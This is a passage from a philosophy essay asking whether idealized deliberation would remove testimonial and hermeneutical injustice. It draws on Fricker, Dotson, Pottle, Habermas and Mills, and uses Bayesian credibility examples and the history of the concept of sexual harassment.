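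Simon's case is more difficult. He is a white employer in a segregated world where Black people get little or no schooling, and he doesn't believe Arthur, a self-taught Black applicant who says he can do the accounts. The stereotype Simon relies on is reliable in that world, and he needn't feel any ill will. Maitra still sees reason to say that Arthur suffers a testimonial injustice. *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"* (Christman, 2012) explains that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson traces such credibility deficits to social structure. Some groups have less access to the usual markers of credibility, such as schooling, and people also favour their own group and come to see the world as their associates do. These deficits can therefore arise without any individual hearer doing anything wrong.

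On Fricker's definition, though, Simon commits no testimonial injustice, because he isn't prejudiced. This makes the argument from definition less reassuring. Although it can guarantee that nobody in the ideal discussion commits a testimonial injustice in her sense, people like Arthur may still tell the truth and not be believed.

### What a bad record costs

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the town council from the night-bus example wants to know whether the last bus regularly leaves early and strands the cleaners. It starts out considering both answers equally likely. Several cleaners then independently report that the bus leaves early. Each cleaner has a 90% chance of reporting correctly, whether or not the bus leaves early, but the council estimates only 60% from its records.

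Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the council should multiply its odds that the bus leaves early by the chance of hearing this report if it does, divided by the chance of hearing it if it doesn't. For a witness who is right with probability r, that factor is r/(1 − r), which is 9 for a witness who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. If the council starts from even odds, one cleaner's report should therefore make it 90% confident that the bus leaves early, but the council ends up only 60% confident.

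Now the depot manager, whom the council rates at 90%, says that the bus leaves on time. His word divides the odds by 9. The council's confidence that the bus leaves early then depends on how many cleaners contradict him:

| Cleaners reporting early departures | Confidence if the council rates them at 60% | Confidence if it rates them at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 46% | over 99.9% |
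| 6 | 56% | over 99.9% |

It takes six cleaners to outweigh one manager, when two should have been enough. It would take more if the council suspected the cleaners of copying one another's stories. At a rating of 50% the factor is 1, so however many cleaners testified, the council would reach the same conclusion as if none had. That comes close to Dotson's testimonial quieting.

Too much trust in the manager can have a similar effect. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues, against Fricker, that credibility can be a finite good and that giving someone too much of it can wrong people, as giving too little can. Suppose the council correctly rates the cleaners at 90% but rates the manager, who also deserves 90%, at 99%. It now takes three cleaners to outweigh him instead of two, although nobody has underrated them. Fricker's view that credibility isn't scarce seems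 right for a speaker on her own, but it is less convincing when two speakers contradict each other.

The same arithmetic applies to Lowe's juror. If the council starts out 95% sure that drivers never leave early, a single cleaner whom it trusts at the full 90% raises its confidence in her story only to about 32%. Hiding her name would not change this, because her story's low probability comes from what the council believed before she spoke.

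### What "full information" has to include

Full information would solve this problem if it included accurate records, but existing records can reflect the same distrust. Suppose the cleaners made a hundred complaints in past years, ninety of them true. The depot clerks didn't believe cleaners, so they closed thirty of the true complaints as "unfounded" without sending anyone to look, and confirmed the other sixty. The file now shows sixty confirmed complaints out of a hundred, which is how the council arrived at 60%.

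If full information means every document the town possesses, the council will read this file carefully and still arrive at 60%, because past disbelief now counts as evidence for disbelieving speakers. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that police, juries and complaints panels must themselves give people a fair hearing, because otherwise some groups cannot contest wrongful treatment. These bodies also produce many of the records that later hearers consult, so their mistakes can outlast the people who made them.

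Knowing how the clerks had compiled the file would help the council. If it learned that nobody had investigated the thirty complaints, it could leave them out and count sixty true complaints out of seventy, or about 86%. That would repair most of the damage even if nobody found out which of the thirty were true. But the method works only if somebody recorded which complaints went uninvestigated, and it does nothing for complaints that the clerks never wrote down or the cleaners never made.

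Unlimited time would help in some cases. The council could send someone to the stop every night for a month, which would give it the kind of fair sample that Silva's Solomon gets around town. But more time wouldn't let anyone go back and observe what a professor did to Carmita Wood in the early 1970s.

Hearers may also have reasons to discount whatever they hear later. According to *Prejudice*, McKenna's review of Begby's 2021 book, Begby thinks a trusted source can warn people in advance not to believe those who will say otherwise, and that they may then be justified in discounting the later testimony. *Against Evidential Preemption* (2026) denies that such warnings have any force as evidence. If Begby is right, hearers could have reason to ignore most of the testimony in a longer discussion. The misleading file is still a problem even if he is wrong.

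Full information could instead mean all the relevant facts, including the minute at which every bus left. The council would then reach the right answer without needing to hear from the cleaners. It would not disbelieve them, but it would learn nothing from them, so it is hard to call this justice to them as knowers. A less drastic version would tell the council how reliable each speaker is and how common early departures are on such routes. The council would then rate the cleaners as 90% reliable and start from sensible odds of an early departure, and their testimony would still matter. This is the kind of full information that settles whether unfair distrust would survive, but no collection of existing records can guarantee it.

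Some philosophers would require reliability from the start. McKenna notes that it makes some sense to fault a person whose beliefs about a subject are mostly false, even if they fit his evidence well. An ideal of deliberation could use that standard to admit only hearers whose beliefs about other people are reliable. Unfair distrust would then disappear, but only because the ideal starts with hearers whose errors somebody has already corrected.

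If people's concepts were fair, much of the problem might never arise. If cleaners had always had an equal part in shaping the town's stereotypes and its standards for judging claims, the clerks would have been less likely to close their complaints unread. Listeners would still make individual mistakes. In one of Fricker's examples, a listener takes a painfully shy man for a liar because he avoids her eyes and pauses as if working out his story. But such mistakes would be less likely to fall repeatedly on the same groups.

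### Keeping quiet under fair rules

The cleaners complained, whereas people who smother their testimony, in Dotson's sense, hold it back. Fair rules can prevent a boss from punishing an employee for what she says, but they can't prevent listeners from drawing false conclusions, which was the danger for the woman in Crenshaw's example. She has an equal right to speak but a good reason not to use it, so the minutes of the meeting would show nothing wrong.

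Lina's experience shows how people come to expect that others will dismiss what they say. She stops taking part after the group ignores her. Later she offers the student philosophy club a paper on women who influenced the meditative tradition before Descartes, and the organizer tells her that nobody wants to hear about that. Davis argues that people who are often treated this way have reason to take part less or stay away, if only to avoid the annoyance and embarrassment. Smothering in Dotson's sense requires a risk of harmful misunderstanding, so this kind of silence doesn't always qualify. But guaranteeing people a turn to speak doesn't remove that risk or the annoyance and embarrassment they expect.

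A defender of the ideal might again reply that it excludes the problem by definition, since Habermas's rules forbid any coercion that stops people from using their right to speak, and Dotson describes smothered testimony as coerced. But if coercion means only threats and penalties, smothering can occur without breaking the rules. If it also includes the pressure an uncomprehending audience puts on a speaker, the rules require competent hearers, and a chairman can no more enforce that than he can enforce fair judgement.

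Full information would make the hearers competent, or at least less ignorant, but the speaker also has to know that they have changed. If Warman's patient, whose last two doctors blamed her for her partner's violence, now saw a doctor who would understand her perfectly but gave no sign of it, she would still have good reason to keep quiet. So the information has to include what speakers can expect from their audience, or the hearers have to show their competence, for instance by asking questions. Extra time lets a speaker test the hearers with something minor first, but if they respond badly, she has a better reason for silence than before.

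Her silence also affects what hearers can reasonably conclude. Suppose an employer hears of five cases of harassment in a year. If he assumes that half the women affected come forward, though none of Farley's students had, he will estimate that there were ten cases. If only one woman in twenty comes forward, there were a hundred. His estimate gives him reason to think harassment is rare, and if he therefore doubts the next woman who complains, other women will have another reason to say nothing.

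## Would missing concepts survive ideal conditions?

An employer who underestimates sexual harassment because few women report it still has the concept, which employers in 1974 lacked. Even unprejudiced listeners who gave Carmita Wood exactly the credibility she deserved would still have had to fit her story into the categories they had.

The political theorist Justin Pottle thinks that deliberation in general has this problem. His article *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024) addresses the view that citizens are equals in public debate when each speaker's influence matches the strength of her reasons. He considers this view incomplete because it overlooks how people acquired the concepts they use to state and weigh reasons.

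### Pottle's argument

People come to a discussion with inherited concepts. Pottle borrows an image from the psychologist William James, who wrote that our ancestors carved our world out of raw material, as sculptors do, by rejecting parts of it. Any set of concepts draws attention to some things and away from others, so Pottle does not object to partiality as such.

His objection concerns how the partiality arose. People revise a concept when it stops fitting their experience. But a concept that causes one person trouble may suit another, who will see no reason to change it until he hears about the trouble. The resulting concepts are still partial even if everyone has an equal part in this exchange, but nobody has been treated unequally. If a society regularly excludes some groups from the exchange, its concepts come to favour everyone else.

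A fair discussion that uses these concepts will then weaken some speakers' claims. Sociologists have found that claims are most likely to spread when they fit what people already assume. If two speakers have equally good arguments and equal time, the one with the more familiar claim has less to explain, even if the speakers' names are hidden.

Pottle's main example is punishment. American support for the death penalty has declined, and researchers attribute the decline to the argument that courts make mistakes and will execute innocent people. This argument is compatible with retribution, the idea that the guilty deserve to suffer. A former prisoner who wants to challenge that idea has a harder task. Prisoners have had almost no part in the debates that made retribution seem natural, yet she has to use the language of those debates to be understood, even by well-meaning listeners who follow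 all the rules.

The example is better evidence that shared concepts favor one side than that a concept is missing. "Rehabilitation" is an ordinary word that her audience will understand. Retribution may also be familiar partly because the idea has some merit. Excluding prisoners from the debate doesn't make it false, but it does give everyone else a reason to re-examine the idea and to be suspicious of how easily arguments from it persuade them.

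Pottle identifies three harms to speakers in this position. They have less influence, because their audience may lack the concepts needed to understand their claims. They lose the respect of being heard on their own terms, because they must describe themselves in a vocabulary that leaves out their experience. And the group's decisions are less likely to give their interests equal weight, because discussion starts from other people's idea of what their problems are. A listener can contribute to all three harms while believing everything the speakers say. The harms don't always occur together. For example, a sympathetic committee might guess correctly what former prisoners need and still never hear them on their own terms.

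### Where shared concepts come from

Fricker describes contributing to shared meanings as something people do face to face. On this picture, a society's concepts come out of countless conversations. Pottle doubts that conversation is enough, because it doesn't explain how people with no connection to each other come to share a concept, or why an idea stays stable through millions of conversations. If conversation were enough, we would expect enormous variety, but many stereotypes are uniform.

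Pottle prefers an account he finds in John Dewey, in which news organizations, entertainment companies and political campaigns send the same material to millions of people, who rework it in conversation, and the institutions sometimes take up the results. If the institutions favour some groups, the concepts will too. American commercial news outlets, for example, have reason to please affluent readers whom advertisers want and readers who will pay for subscriptions. They also tend to cater to the largest and most uniform group in their market. Insecure, badly paid jobs make it harder to recruit journalists from disadvantaged groups. Pottle cites research finding that television news shows Black people in crime stories more often than the facts warrant. Frequent viewers of local news are more likely to hold false beliefs about crime and race. This can happen even if the journalists are not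 prejudiced.

The history of sexual harassment supports Pottle more on how concepts spread than on how they begin. Farley's students and colleagues developed the concept by talking. Baker reports that when Sauvigné then wrote to women lawyers around the country to ask whether they had such cases, few replied. *The New York Times* covered the Ithaca speak-out in August 1975, and the feminist magazine *Ms.* ran a cover story in November 1977. Sauvigné and her colleague Susan Meyer began to appear regularly on national television. A few dozen people could develop the concept, but a woman could not expect a stranger to understand it until the press had spread it.

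This part of Pottle's case is therefore stronger against real deliberation than against idealized deliberation. In an imagined discussion every participant can hear every other, so they don't need newspapers. On Pottle's account, people repair their concepts by telling one another where the concepts don't fit, and an ideal discussion could continue until they had finished. The mass media help to explain which concepts people would bring to the discussion, but that doesn't settle whether they would leave with the same ones.

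### A fair meeting in Ithaca

Suppose that in the summer of 1974, before Farley taught her class, everyone in Ithaca who works or employs people meets to agree on workplace rules. Wood is there, along with the professor, the deans, the secretaries and the waitresses. Anyone may put anything on the agenda, and nobody can lose a job over what they say. To isolate the effect of the missing concept, suppose also that everyone believes everyone else's account of what happened.

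Protection from reprisals would be a great improvement on the real Ithaca, and some women who would otherwise have stayed silent would probably speak. But when Wood proposes a rule, she has to say what it forbids. A ban on touching would cover the professor brushing against her but not jiggling his hand in his pocket. A ban on offensive behaviour would lead to a long argument about manners. The professor might admit to everything she describes and sincerely call it friendliness. A secretary in Kate Harps's position, who thinks there is something wrong with her, would not complain. The meeting could end in unanimous agreement on lighting, ventilation and an appeal for courtesy.

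Real judges did something similar with much the same information. According to Baker, six federal district courts published opinions between 1974 and 1976 in cases brought by women who objected to sexual coercion at work. All but one held that it was not sex discrimination, treating it as a personal and isolated problem unrelated to employment. This is an imperfect test, because the judges may have been prejudiced and were deciding only what a 1964 statute covered. Still, the women described what had happened to them in a formal hearing, and most of the courts classified it as personal, as the unemployment office had done with Wood.

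With fair concepts, the professor's behaviour would probably already have a name, and Wood could simply propose at the meeting to ban it. Pottle cautions that even a community of equals would be missing some concepts, because people would still have experiences that others did not. These gaps would no longer result from exclusion, however, and anyone who noticed one could expect a proper hearing.

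In a case between these two, the meeting's participants have the concepts of 1974 but also full information and unlimited time. A defender of the ideal can argue that they would eventually invent the missing concept, because Farley's group took only months and the name they chose combines two ordinary English words.

### Could facts and time supply the concept?

Most of the facts about a single incident don't require a new vocabulary. Anyone in 1974 could report where a man had put his hand. Counting the women who left their jobs for the same reason as Wood is harder, because someone first has to decide which reasons are the same.

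Suppose the unemployment office has 200 files marked "personal". Sixty concern bosses like Wood's, and the rest concern weddings, sick parents and long bus rides. The office can truthfully tell the meeting that 200 people left for personal reasons. If it hands over the full contents, the participants could find the sixty, but they could also sort the files by age, street or month, and they couldn't tell from the files which sorting matters. Anyone who gives them "the sixty relevant files" has already largely formed the concept.

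Something like this happened in August 1976, when the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a new group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's organizations. Baker reports that every group that replied had received calls about sexual assault connected with work, but few had any information on the subject and none had a programme to help. Hardly anyone had put the callers' reports together. The survey also gives the optimist some support, since the groups could answer as soon as somebody asked the right question.

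Whether unlimited time would lead someone to a missing concept depends partly on where new concepts come from. Beverley argues that some must arise from nothing. If Wood could have assembled the concept of sexual harassment from ideas she already had, then she merely failed to draw an inference, and her case would not be hermeneutical injustice. Beverley thinks it clearly was, so he concludes that the concept could not have been implicit in those ideas. If he is right, people could reason from their old concepts forever without reaching the new one.

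The argument moves too quickly from how to classify Wood's case to what her concepts contained. One could equally conclude that failing to draw an inference is sometimes an injustice, for instance when a society has kept a group from doing the necessary thinking together. What is implicit in a set of concepts can still be hard to find, just as mathematicians may need centuries to find a theorem implicit in its axioms.

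The early lawsuits also suggest that people built the concept at least partly out of existing ones. Three of the six women who brought them, Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, were Black. Barnes and Williams worked for federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. Baker thinks their familiarity with the subject helped them see a boss's sexual demands as discrimination too. A long discussion could well produce a similar step if somebody in it had the relevant experience.

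Unlimited time, however, lets people continue deliberating without giving them a reason to. A discussion naturally ends when nobody has further objections, and the secretary who blames herself has none. More thought could make her surer that the fault was hers.

Consciousness-raising, in which women compared their experiences and looked for what they had in common, gave Farley's students a reason to look again at their own. Farley turned to it because she could find little written about women and work. *Time* connects the campaign against harassment with earlier movements against rape and battering, which had grown out of the same practice. The students arrived at their claim by noticing how alike their stories were, rather than starting with a claim for others to attack or defend.

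Who was in the room also mattered. Farley and colleagues announced in their press release that no journalists could attend the speak-out, so that women could be as honest as possible, and Farley described such events as women talking to women. Habermas's rules keep nobody out, but excluding some people seems to have helped here. Even if women in an ideal discussion had nothing to fear from men's presence, it could still change what they discussed. With the professor in the room, the conversation is likely to turn to whether he meant any harm, whereas in Farley's class it turned to whether the same thing had happened to anyone else. An ideal discussion could include separate meetings, but a guarantee of equal voice doesn't ensure that anyone will think of holding them.

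The campaigners learned some things by trying to help people. The Alliance at first hoped that rape crisis centres would take on harassment as part of their work, and only later decided that the two problems were very different. An ideal discussion might let participants leave, run a telephone service for a few years and report back. But it would then resemble a further period of history more than a meeting, and the participants would have moved some way from the concepts of 1974 towards the fair ones.

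### Different conversations, different concepts

Even if the participants were sure to invent a concept, they might not invent the one we have. The campaigners disagreed about what they had found. Wood compared the conduct to bad lighting, which makes it a workplace hazard. Janet Oestreich, a waitress and bartender quoted in the same press release, complained about customers as well as bosses, because she depended on customers for tips. The Alliance often treated harassment as a form of violence. Farley's 1978 book defined it as unsolicited male behaviour that asserts a woman's "sex role over her function as a worker" (quoted in Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment*). Freada Klein of the Alliance criticized the book for leaving out class and race.

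These ideas would produce different rules. If harassment is a hazard, an employer should prevent it whoever causes it, including customers. If it is sex discrimination, someone must show that women fared worse than men, and a boss who harasses both might escape liability. Farley's definition doesn't cover a man harassed by another man. Participants who heard from Oestreich first might build their concept around customers, while those who heard from Wood first might think mainly of supervisors. Once either group had a concept that worked reasonably well, later speakers would have to fit their experiences into it.

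There may therefore be no single answer to what people would agree on. With unlimited time, the participants could compare all these versions and perhaps settle on one, but nothing guarantees that they would. The problem is limited, because under every version the professor acted wrongly and Wood had a good reason to leave her job. The order of discussion matters more in cases such as the customer or the male victim, where the concepts lead to different answers. Ideal deliberation could settle Wood's claim for benefits without settling a full set of workplace rules.

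### What Habermas's ideal allows

Habermas (1998) argues in *Communicative Ethics* that participants must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, including the language of those descriptions. They may also argue about what counts as a good reason. He wanted discussion to include each person's "interests and value-orientations", partly so that it would not marginalize any group's understanding of itself and the world. The philosopher Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), adds that people's needs and interests are themselves open to discussion and change.

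This requires more of participants than the rules Habermas listed in 1983 do. At the Ithaca meeting, Wood could object to the word "personal" and ask why a reason that drives someone out of her job has nothing to do with work. The others would have to answer her and be ready to give up the word.

Habermas also held that anyone who claims something is true has a duty to defend it against all future objections, in an argument that could in principle go on indefinitely. He treated the rightness of moral norms similarly. The rules the meeting adopted in 1974 would therefore be provisional, and the women could reopen them the following spring with their new concept. This is a good answer to the charge that his ideal would permanently approve whatever people could express in 1974. But it also means that no discussion with an end date can settle a rule for good, and Wood needs a decision on her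 benefits now.

Participants can be free to challenge a concept, and others can be willing to listen, without anyone being able to see what is wrong with it. Habermas accepted that every justification starts from some background understanding. If the fault lies in that background, participants have to find it using the same ideas that may keep them from seeing it.

### When the standards themselves are unfit

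Dotson's third-order exclusion is the extreme form of this difficulty. Pottle uses her work to argue that deliberation is good at finding contradictions among the things people accept, but much worse at revealing that they have accepted the wrong things. His example is the death penalty debate, in which the argument about innocent prisoners changed many people's minds about executions but left their belief in retribution almost unchanged. He doubts that changing the rules of debate, such as by giving disadvantaged speakers more time or more weight, would be enough, because participants would still judge what they heard by the same ideas.

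*The Unlevel Knowing Field* (Bailey 2014), a commentary on Dotson, presents marital rape as a case of ordinary hermeneutical injustice, but the example also helps to explain the problem here. Where people assume that marriage gives a husband unlimited sexual access to his wife, "marital rape" is a contradiction in terms. If a wife in an ideal discussion says that her husband raped her, the others will think she has contradicted herself. Consistency is a good standard, but the more carefully they apply it, the more confident they will be that she is wrong.

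A simple model shows why more time might not help. Suppose most people at the Ithaca meeting believe that a boss who touches his secretary is flirting, that women who object to flirting lack humour, and that how two people get on is their own affair. They are open-minded and will discuss any of these beliefs, but they give one up only if it fits badly with the other two. When Wood says it wasn't flirting because she hated it, they put her reaction down to a lack of humour. When she says she has a sense of humour, they wonder why she objects to a little flirting. When she says the matter concerns her work, they see only a misunderstanding between two people. This could continue indefinitely. A different set of three beliefs might fit together just as well, but they can't reach it by changing one belief at a time.

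Full information could break the circle, because it is harder to believe that sixty women all lack humour than that one does, but someone would first have to pick out the sixty files. Alternatively, someone could propose replacing all three beliefs together, which is roughly what the campaigners did.

Their success also suggests that the word "personal" was less resilient than the worldview in Dotson's cave. In July 1977, three years after Barnes lost her case, a federal appeals court ruled in her favour. Baker notes that Spottswood Robinson, the judge who wrote the opinion, was a Black man who had been a leader in the civil rights movement. Other appeals courts followed. Argument was not the only cause. By then the campaigners had attracted much publicity, and in another case a plaintiff's lawyer packed the courtroom with students. But the courts changed their minds without first acquiring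 a different history.

A critic of Dotson could go further and say that nobody can give an example of a flaw that nobody can detect, because anyone who can describe it has already begun to detect it. This is true, so third-order exclusion can't show that an ideal discussion would go wrong about any particular subject. It does show that the participants can run out of objections while something is still wrong.

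Perhaps they could watch for failures of understanding instead. *Challenging Testimonies as a Tool for Epistemic Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (2023), a student thesis, argues that testimony from marginalized people can transform a discussion only if the dominant group can fail to understand it. Listeners who realize they don't understand have evidence that their concepts are too limited. An ideal of deliberation could therefore require that no agreement count as final while someone still says the others haven't understood her.

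This might have worked for Wood, whose listeners could have noticed that none of their categories quite fitted. It would work less well in Dotson's cave, where the other prisoners understand the speaker's words but think she is mad. According to Dotson, they would have to give her full credibility, be ready to change their concepts radically, and work out what in their whole way of life keeps them from accepting what she tells them. An ideal can stipulate credibility and openness, but the participants would not know where to start looking for the obstacle.

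Bailey suspects that argument is the wrong tool for this. She complains that Dotson relies almost entirely on intellectual resources, and says people sometimes need to sing, pray, laugh or write poetry to glimpse what their usual concepts hide. Habermas's rules let people express attitudes and desires, so they needn't forbid a poem. But Cohen's procedure requires that only the better argument persuade anyone. If Bailey is right, this could make some flaws harder to find than in an ordinary political movement.

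## Do these injustices discredit the ideal or depend on it?

Even under fair rules, some speakers may be disbelieved and others may lack the words they need. Calling these outcomes injustices seems to require some idea of a fair hearing, so critics who reject idealized deliberation because of them may need the ideal they attack. A milder response is to repair the ideal by accounting for these injustices in the theory.

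### Mills against ideal theory

Charles Mills, a Jamaican philosopher who wrote mainly about race, attacked this way of theorizing in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005). His main target was John Rawls, who first worked out principles for a perfectly just society and left most questions about injustice for later. Mills complained that philosophers who start there say almost nothing about oppression, although it has shaped most real societies. They also assume that people see their own society clearly, so their model has no place for jurors who sincerely believe that Black men are liars. He called the approach ideology because he thought it suited those who mostly practise it, white men from comfortable backgrounds whose lives come closest to the model.

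Mills relied on a distinction drawn by the British philosopher Onora O'Neill, in which abstraction leaves out something true and idealization assumes something false. A road map that omits the trees is an abstraction, and a driver can still trust what it shows, but one that shows a nonexistent bridge is an idealization and could mislead her dangerously. A description of the imaginary Ithaca meeting that omits everyone's hair colour only abstracts. A description in which nobody is prejudiced idealizes, and the real inhabitants of Ithaca might not agree to what these imaginary ones accept. Physicists also idealize when they assume a plane without friction, but they know how to correct for friction afterwards, and Mills complains, in effect, that political philosophers seldom make such corrections.

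He did not object to abstraction, since he thought philosophers needed general concepts such as patriarchy and white supremacy to describe oppression at all. Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, doubts that even this kind of abstraction is safe, because power influences judgements about whose experiences and interests count. A theorist has to decide which details to omit, and may omit the wrong ones, as Freada Klein thought Farley had done with class and race.

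How much Mills's argument damages idealized deliberation depends on how people use the ideal. Those who use it as a standard don't claim that real deliberation meets it, just as someone who holds that jurors should judge without prejudice doesn't claim that they do. Some versions of the ideal also address oppression directly. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund 2006) describes an ideal in which everyone has an equal say, "untainted by prejudice or by differences in wealth, power, or dishonesty".

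The argument is stronger when applied to what a particular list of conditions omits. Neither Habermas nor Cohen requires fair concepts, so an observer who checked the Ithaca meeting against either list could find nothing wrong with it. An ideal can therefore conceal a wrong that its author never considered, but not every ideal must. Mills himself later adapted Rawls's thought experiment, asking which remedies people would choose if they knew that their society had a racist history but didn't know their own race. This is also a hypothetical agreement, but it includes the history of injustice that Rawls's version left out.

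### Dieleman's repair

Susan Dieleman would keep the ideal and add to it. Her article *Epistemic Justice and Democratic Legitimacy* (2015) starts from a feminist criticism of deliberative democracy, the view that free public reasoning among citizens makes laws legitimate. Iris Marion Young, Nancy Fraser and Seyla Benhabib found that its defenders endorse formal inclusion but generally neglect substantive inclusion. Roughly, people are formally included if they may attend and speak, and substantively included if what they say also has a fair chance of affecting the result.

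Dieleman thinks Fricker's account can help people detect failures of inclusion in a discussion and can serve as a model for designing more inclusive ones. Lina's case illustrates the first use. Her discussion group ignored her suggestion to look at page forty-five but turned to the page as soon as another student mentioned it. An attendance list and a count of who spoke would not reveal this failure. An observer using Fricker's account would ask how much credibility the others gave Lina and whether it matched her evidence, and could compare the group's responses to the two students.

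Deliberation can also include a group without learning from it. Slaviero (2025), in *Epistemic Justice and Decolonial Intersectional Futures in Deliberative Democracy*, criticizes the consultation on Norway's Education Act for systematically excluding the knowledge of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. Slaviero thinks deliberative ideals require participants to recognize different forms of knowledge as well as include different perspectives. Chorny Elizalde, in *Hearing as we see* (2025), thinks Rawls and Habermas, the founders of the theory, cared about inclusion but neglected whether people could have an equal dialogue in practice. He uses epistemic injustice to explain what they missed.

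The repair has limits, some of which come from how narrowly Fricker defines her terms. In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), she insists that testimonial injustice is always an honest misjudgement. Her example comes from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, and Marge Sherwood rightly suspects him. Ripley uses sympathetic-sounding remarks to encourage Dickie's father to dismiss her as hysterical. The father does Marge a testimonial injustice, but Ripley does not, because he knows she is right. An observer looking only for Fricker's two kinds of injustice could therefore notice the father's prejudice but overlook Ripley's manipulation.

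Some failures also happen before the discussion begins. Fricker discusses Elizabeth Anderson's example of a list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated for years, so that courts keep calling the same white men. Nobody disbelieves the experts missing from the list, because nobody asks them anything. Someone would have to look at the list to discover this, because watching the hearings wouldn't reveal it.

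Applying the account also requires judgement. To find a credibility deficit, an observer has to decide how much credibility the evidence warranted, and the observer may share the listeners' prejudices. Lina's case is unusually easy because two people said the same thing ten minutes apart. When only one person has had the experience she reports, there may be nothing similar to compare. A speaker whose argument was bad could also accuse her listeners of prejudice, and listeners accused of prejudice could be too quick to deny it.

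### Does the criticism need the ideal?

Identifying a credibility deficit requires some idea of how much credibility the evidence warrants. Fricker makes a related argument against a view she remembers as fashionable in the 1990s, when many theorists refused to separate truth from power. If knowing something were only a matter of having the power to count as knowing it, the jurors could not wrong Tom Robinson by deciding that he didn't know what had happened, because their decision would settle whether he knew. She concludes that on this view there could be no distinctively epistemic injustice.

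The point also applies to critics of ideal theory. Congdon (2015), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Space of Reasons*, finds that Fricker and Mills are both implicitly committed to realism, roughly the view that things are a certain way whatever powerful people believe about them. When Mills accuses philosophers of concealing oppression, he assumes that the oppression exists.

This helps the defender of the ideal less than it may seem to. Saying that Robinson deserved belief requires a standard for judging one man's testimony, and that standard doesn't involve agendas, votes or unlimited time. Asking how the jurors would have treated the same evidence from a white witness shows that they failed. Hermeneutical marginalization is also judged by comparison. One can know that women had too little say in the concepts of 1974 without knowing what concepts an equal society would have produced. The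 economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the same point about justice in general by observing that one can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest of all.

Habermas could reply that anyone who argues in earnest already presupposes the ideal conditions, but the philosopher Raymond Geuss doubts how much this proves. In Amor Mundi's *Presuppositions* (2019), his reply to Benhabib's defence of Habermas, he grants that people make innumerable assumptions in everyday life. But he asks who "we" are supposed to be, and remarks that people would love to hold others to ideals nobody has realized. A woman who complains that a tribunal ignored her presumably assumes that it ought to have listened, but it takes a much longer argument to show that she also assumes a discussion among everyone affected, with no time limit.

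*The methodological is political*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, criticizes even the modest standard of fitting belief to evidence. It objects that Fricker takes ethical neutrality for granted as an ideal for all thought about the world, and calls for feminist criticism that is openly not neutral. Perhaps an official who felt no concern for women at work could study every detail of Wood's case and still see only a personal matter. If so, a good hearer needs moral sensitivity as well as evidence. This would change the standard for a fair hearing, but the critic would still need a standard to say that the official had fallen short. Haslanger (2021) works within non-ideal theory, which begins from existing injustice, and asks how anyone can be entitled to criticize the shared meanings of their own society.

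Fricker's own method also begins with failure. In *An Interview with Miranda Fricker* (Dieleman 2012), she says she likes to look at what happens when a practice goes wrong, especially from the point of view of the people who lose by it. She considers this habit useful but not compulsory. Five years later she explained it by disagreeing with the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, that all happy families are alike. She thinks a happy family has tensions like any other but has found a way to cope with them. Similarly, a community that exchanges knowledge well has ways of resisting prejudice and other threats to the truth, so even a philosopher interested only in the ideal would have to study those threats first.

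On this approach, the idea of a fair hearing comes from particular cases. Robinson's trial shows that a witness needs hearers who can correct for their prejudices. Wood's claim for benefits shows that a speaker also needs hearers who will consider that their own categories may be at fault. Fricker hopes that philosophers who start this way may eventually arrive at an account of how things should be, "even ideally". The ideal then comes at the end of the inquiry, and people can recognize many injustices before they have an ideal.

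Radi (2025), in *El giro individualista e ideal en la obra de Miranda Fricker*, objects that Fricker abandons this method when she turns to remedies, because she appeals to the virtue of individual hearers. The objection has some force, since a world of virtuous hearers is itself an idealization. But Fricker accepts in her 2017 chapter that good listening can only reduce hermeneutical injustice. Ending it, she says, would take enough social equality to prevent new kinds of marginalization. Such equality is a goal, though a vague one, and comparing one hearing with another would not be enough to work out how to reach it.

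### The problem of second best

When one condition of an ideal fails, satisfying the others may no longer be desirable. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out this problem, called the problem of second best, in 1956. Suppose a monopolist keeps its prices high and its factories pollute a river. Breaking up the monopoly corrects one fault, but lower prices lead to more sales, more production and a dirtier river. Estlund relies on this problem to disagree with Cohen, who wrote that his ideal procedure gives institutions "a model that they should mirror, so far as possible".

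The same thing can happen when people hide speakers' names. Suppose a committee in 1974 reads many letters from employees, including 100 from women who truthfully describe how their bosses harassed them. The committee will act on a letter only if it believes the writer and recognizes what she describes as a workplace problem. With names attached, prejudice leads the committee to believe only 50 of the 100. But readers can also see from the names that nearly all letters of this kind come from women, which makes some readers suspect that these are more than private quarrels. The committee recognizes a workplace problem in 60% of the letters it believes, so it acts on 30.

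Without names, the committee believes 90 of the letters. But it no longer has the clue the names gave, so it recognizes a problem at work in only 20% of those 90 and acts on 18. If the committee had the concept of sexual harassment, it would recognize the problem in every letter it believed, with or without names.

| | Names attached | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of 1974 | 30 letters acted on | 18 letters acted on |
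| Concept of sexual harassment available | 50 letters acted on | 90 letters acted on |

Removing the names therefore helps the women greatly if the committee has the concept and hurts them if it doesn't. The figures are invented, and others would give different results. Here the committee believes 1.8 times as many letters once the names are removed, so the women are worse off only if its recognition rate falls by more than that factor, from 60% to below about 33%.

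There are reasons to expect some fall. Fricker told Dieleman that a good hearer who can't make sense of a speaker should consider that the shared stock of concepts may be at fault. A reader has more reason to consider this if he knows that the writer's group had little part in building that stock. Without her name, the letter may just look muddled. But written, unsigned statements protect people whose manner listeners misread. Fricker mentions speakers who lower their eyes out of deference and seem ashamed, and notes that Margaret Thatcher trained herself to speak in a deeper voice to gain authority in Parliament. A clerk could also hide the names and tell the committee how many of the letters came from women, but only if somebody thought to count them.

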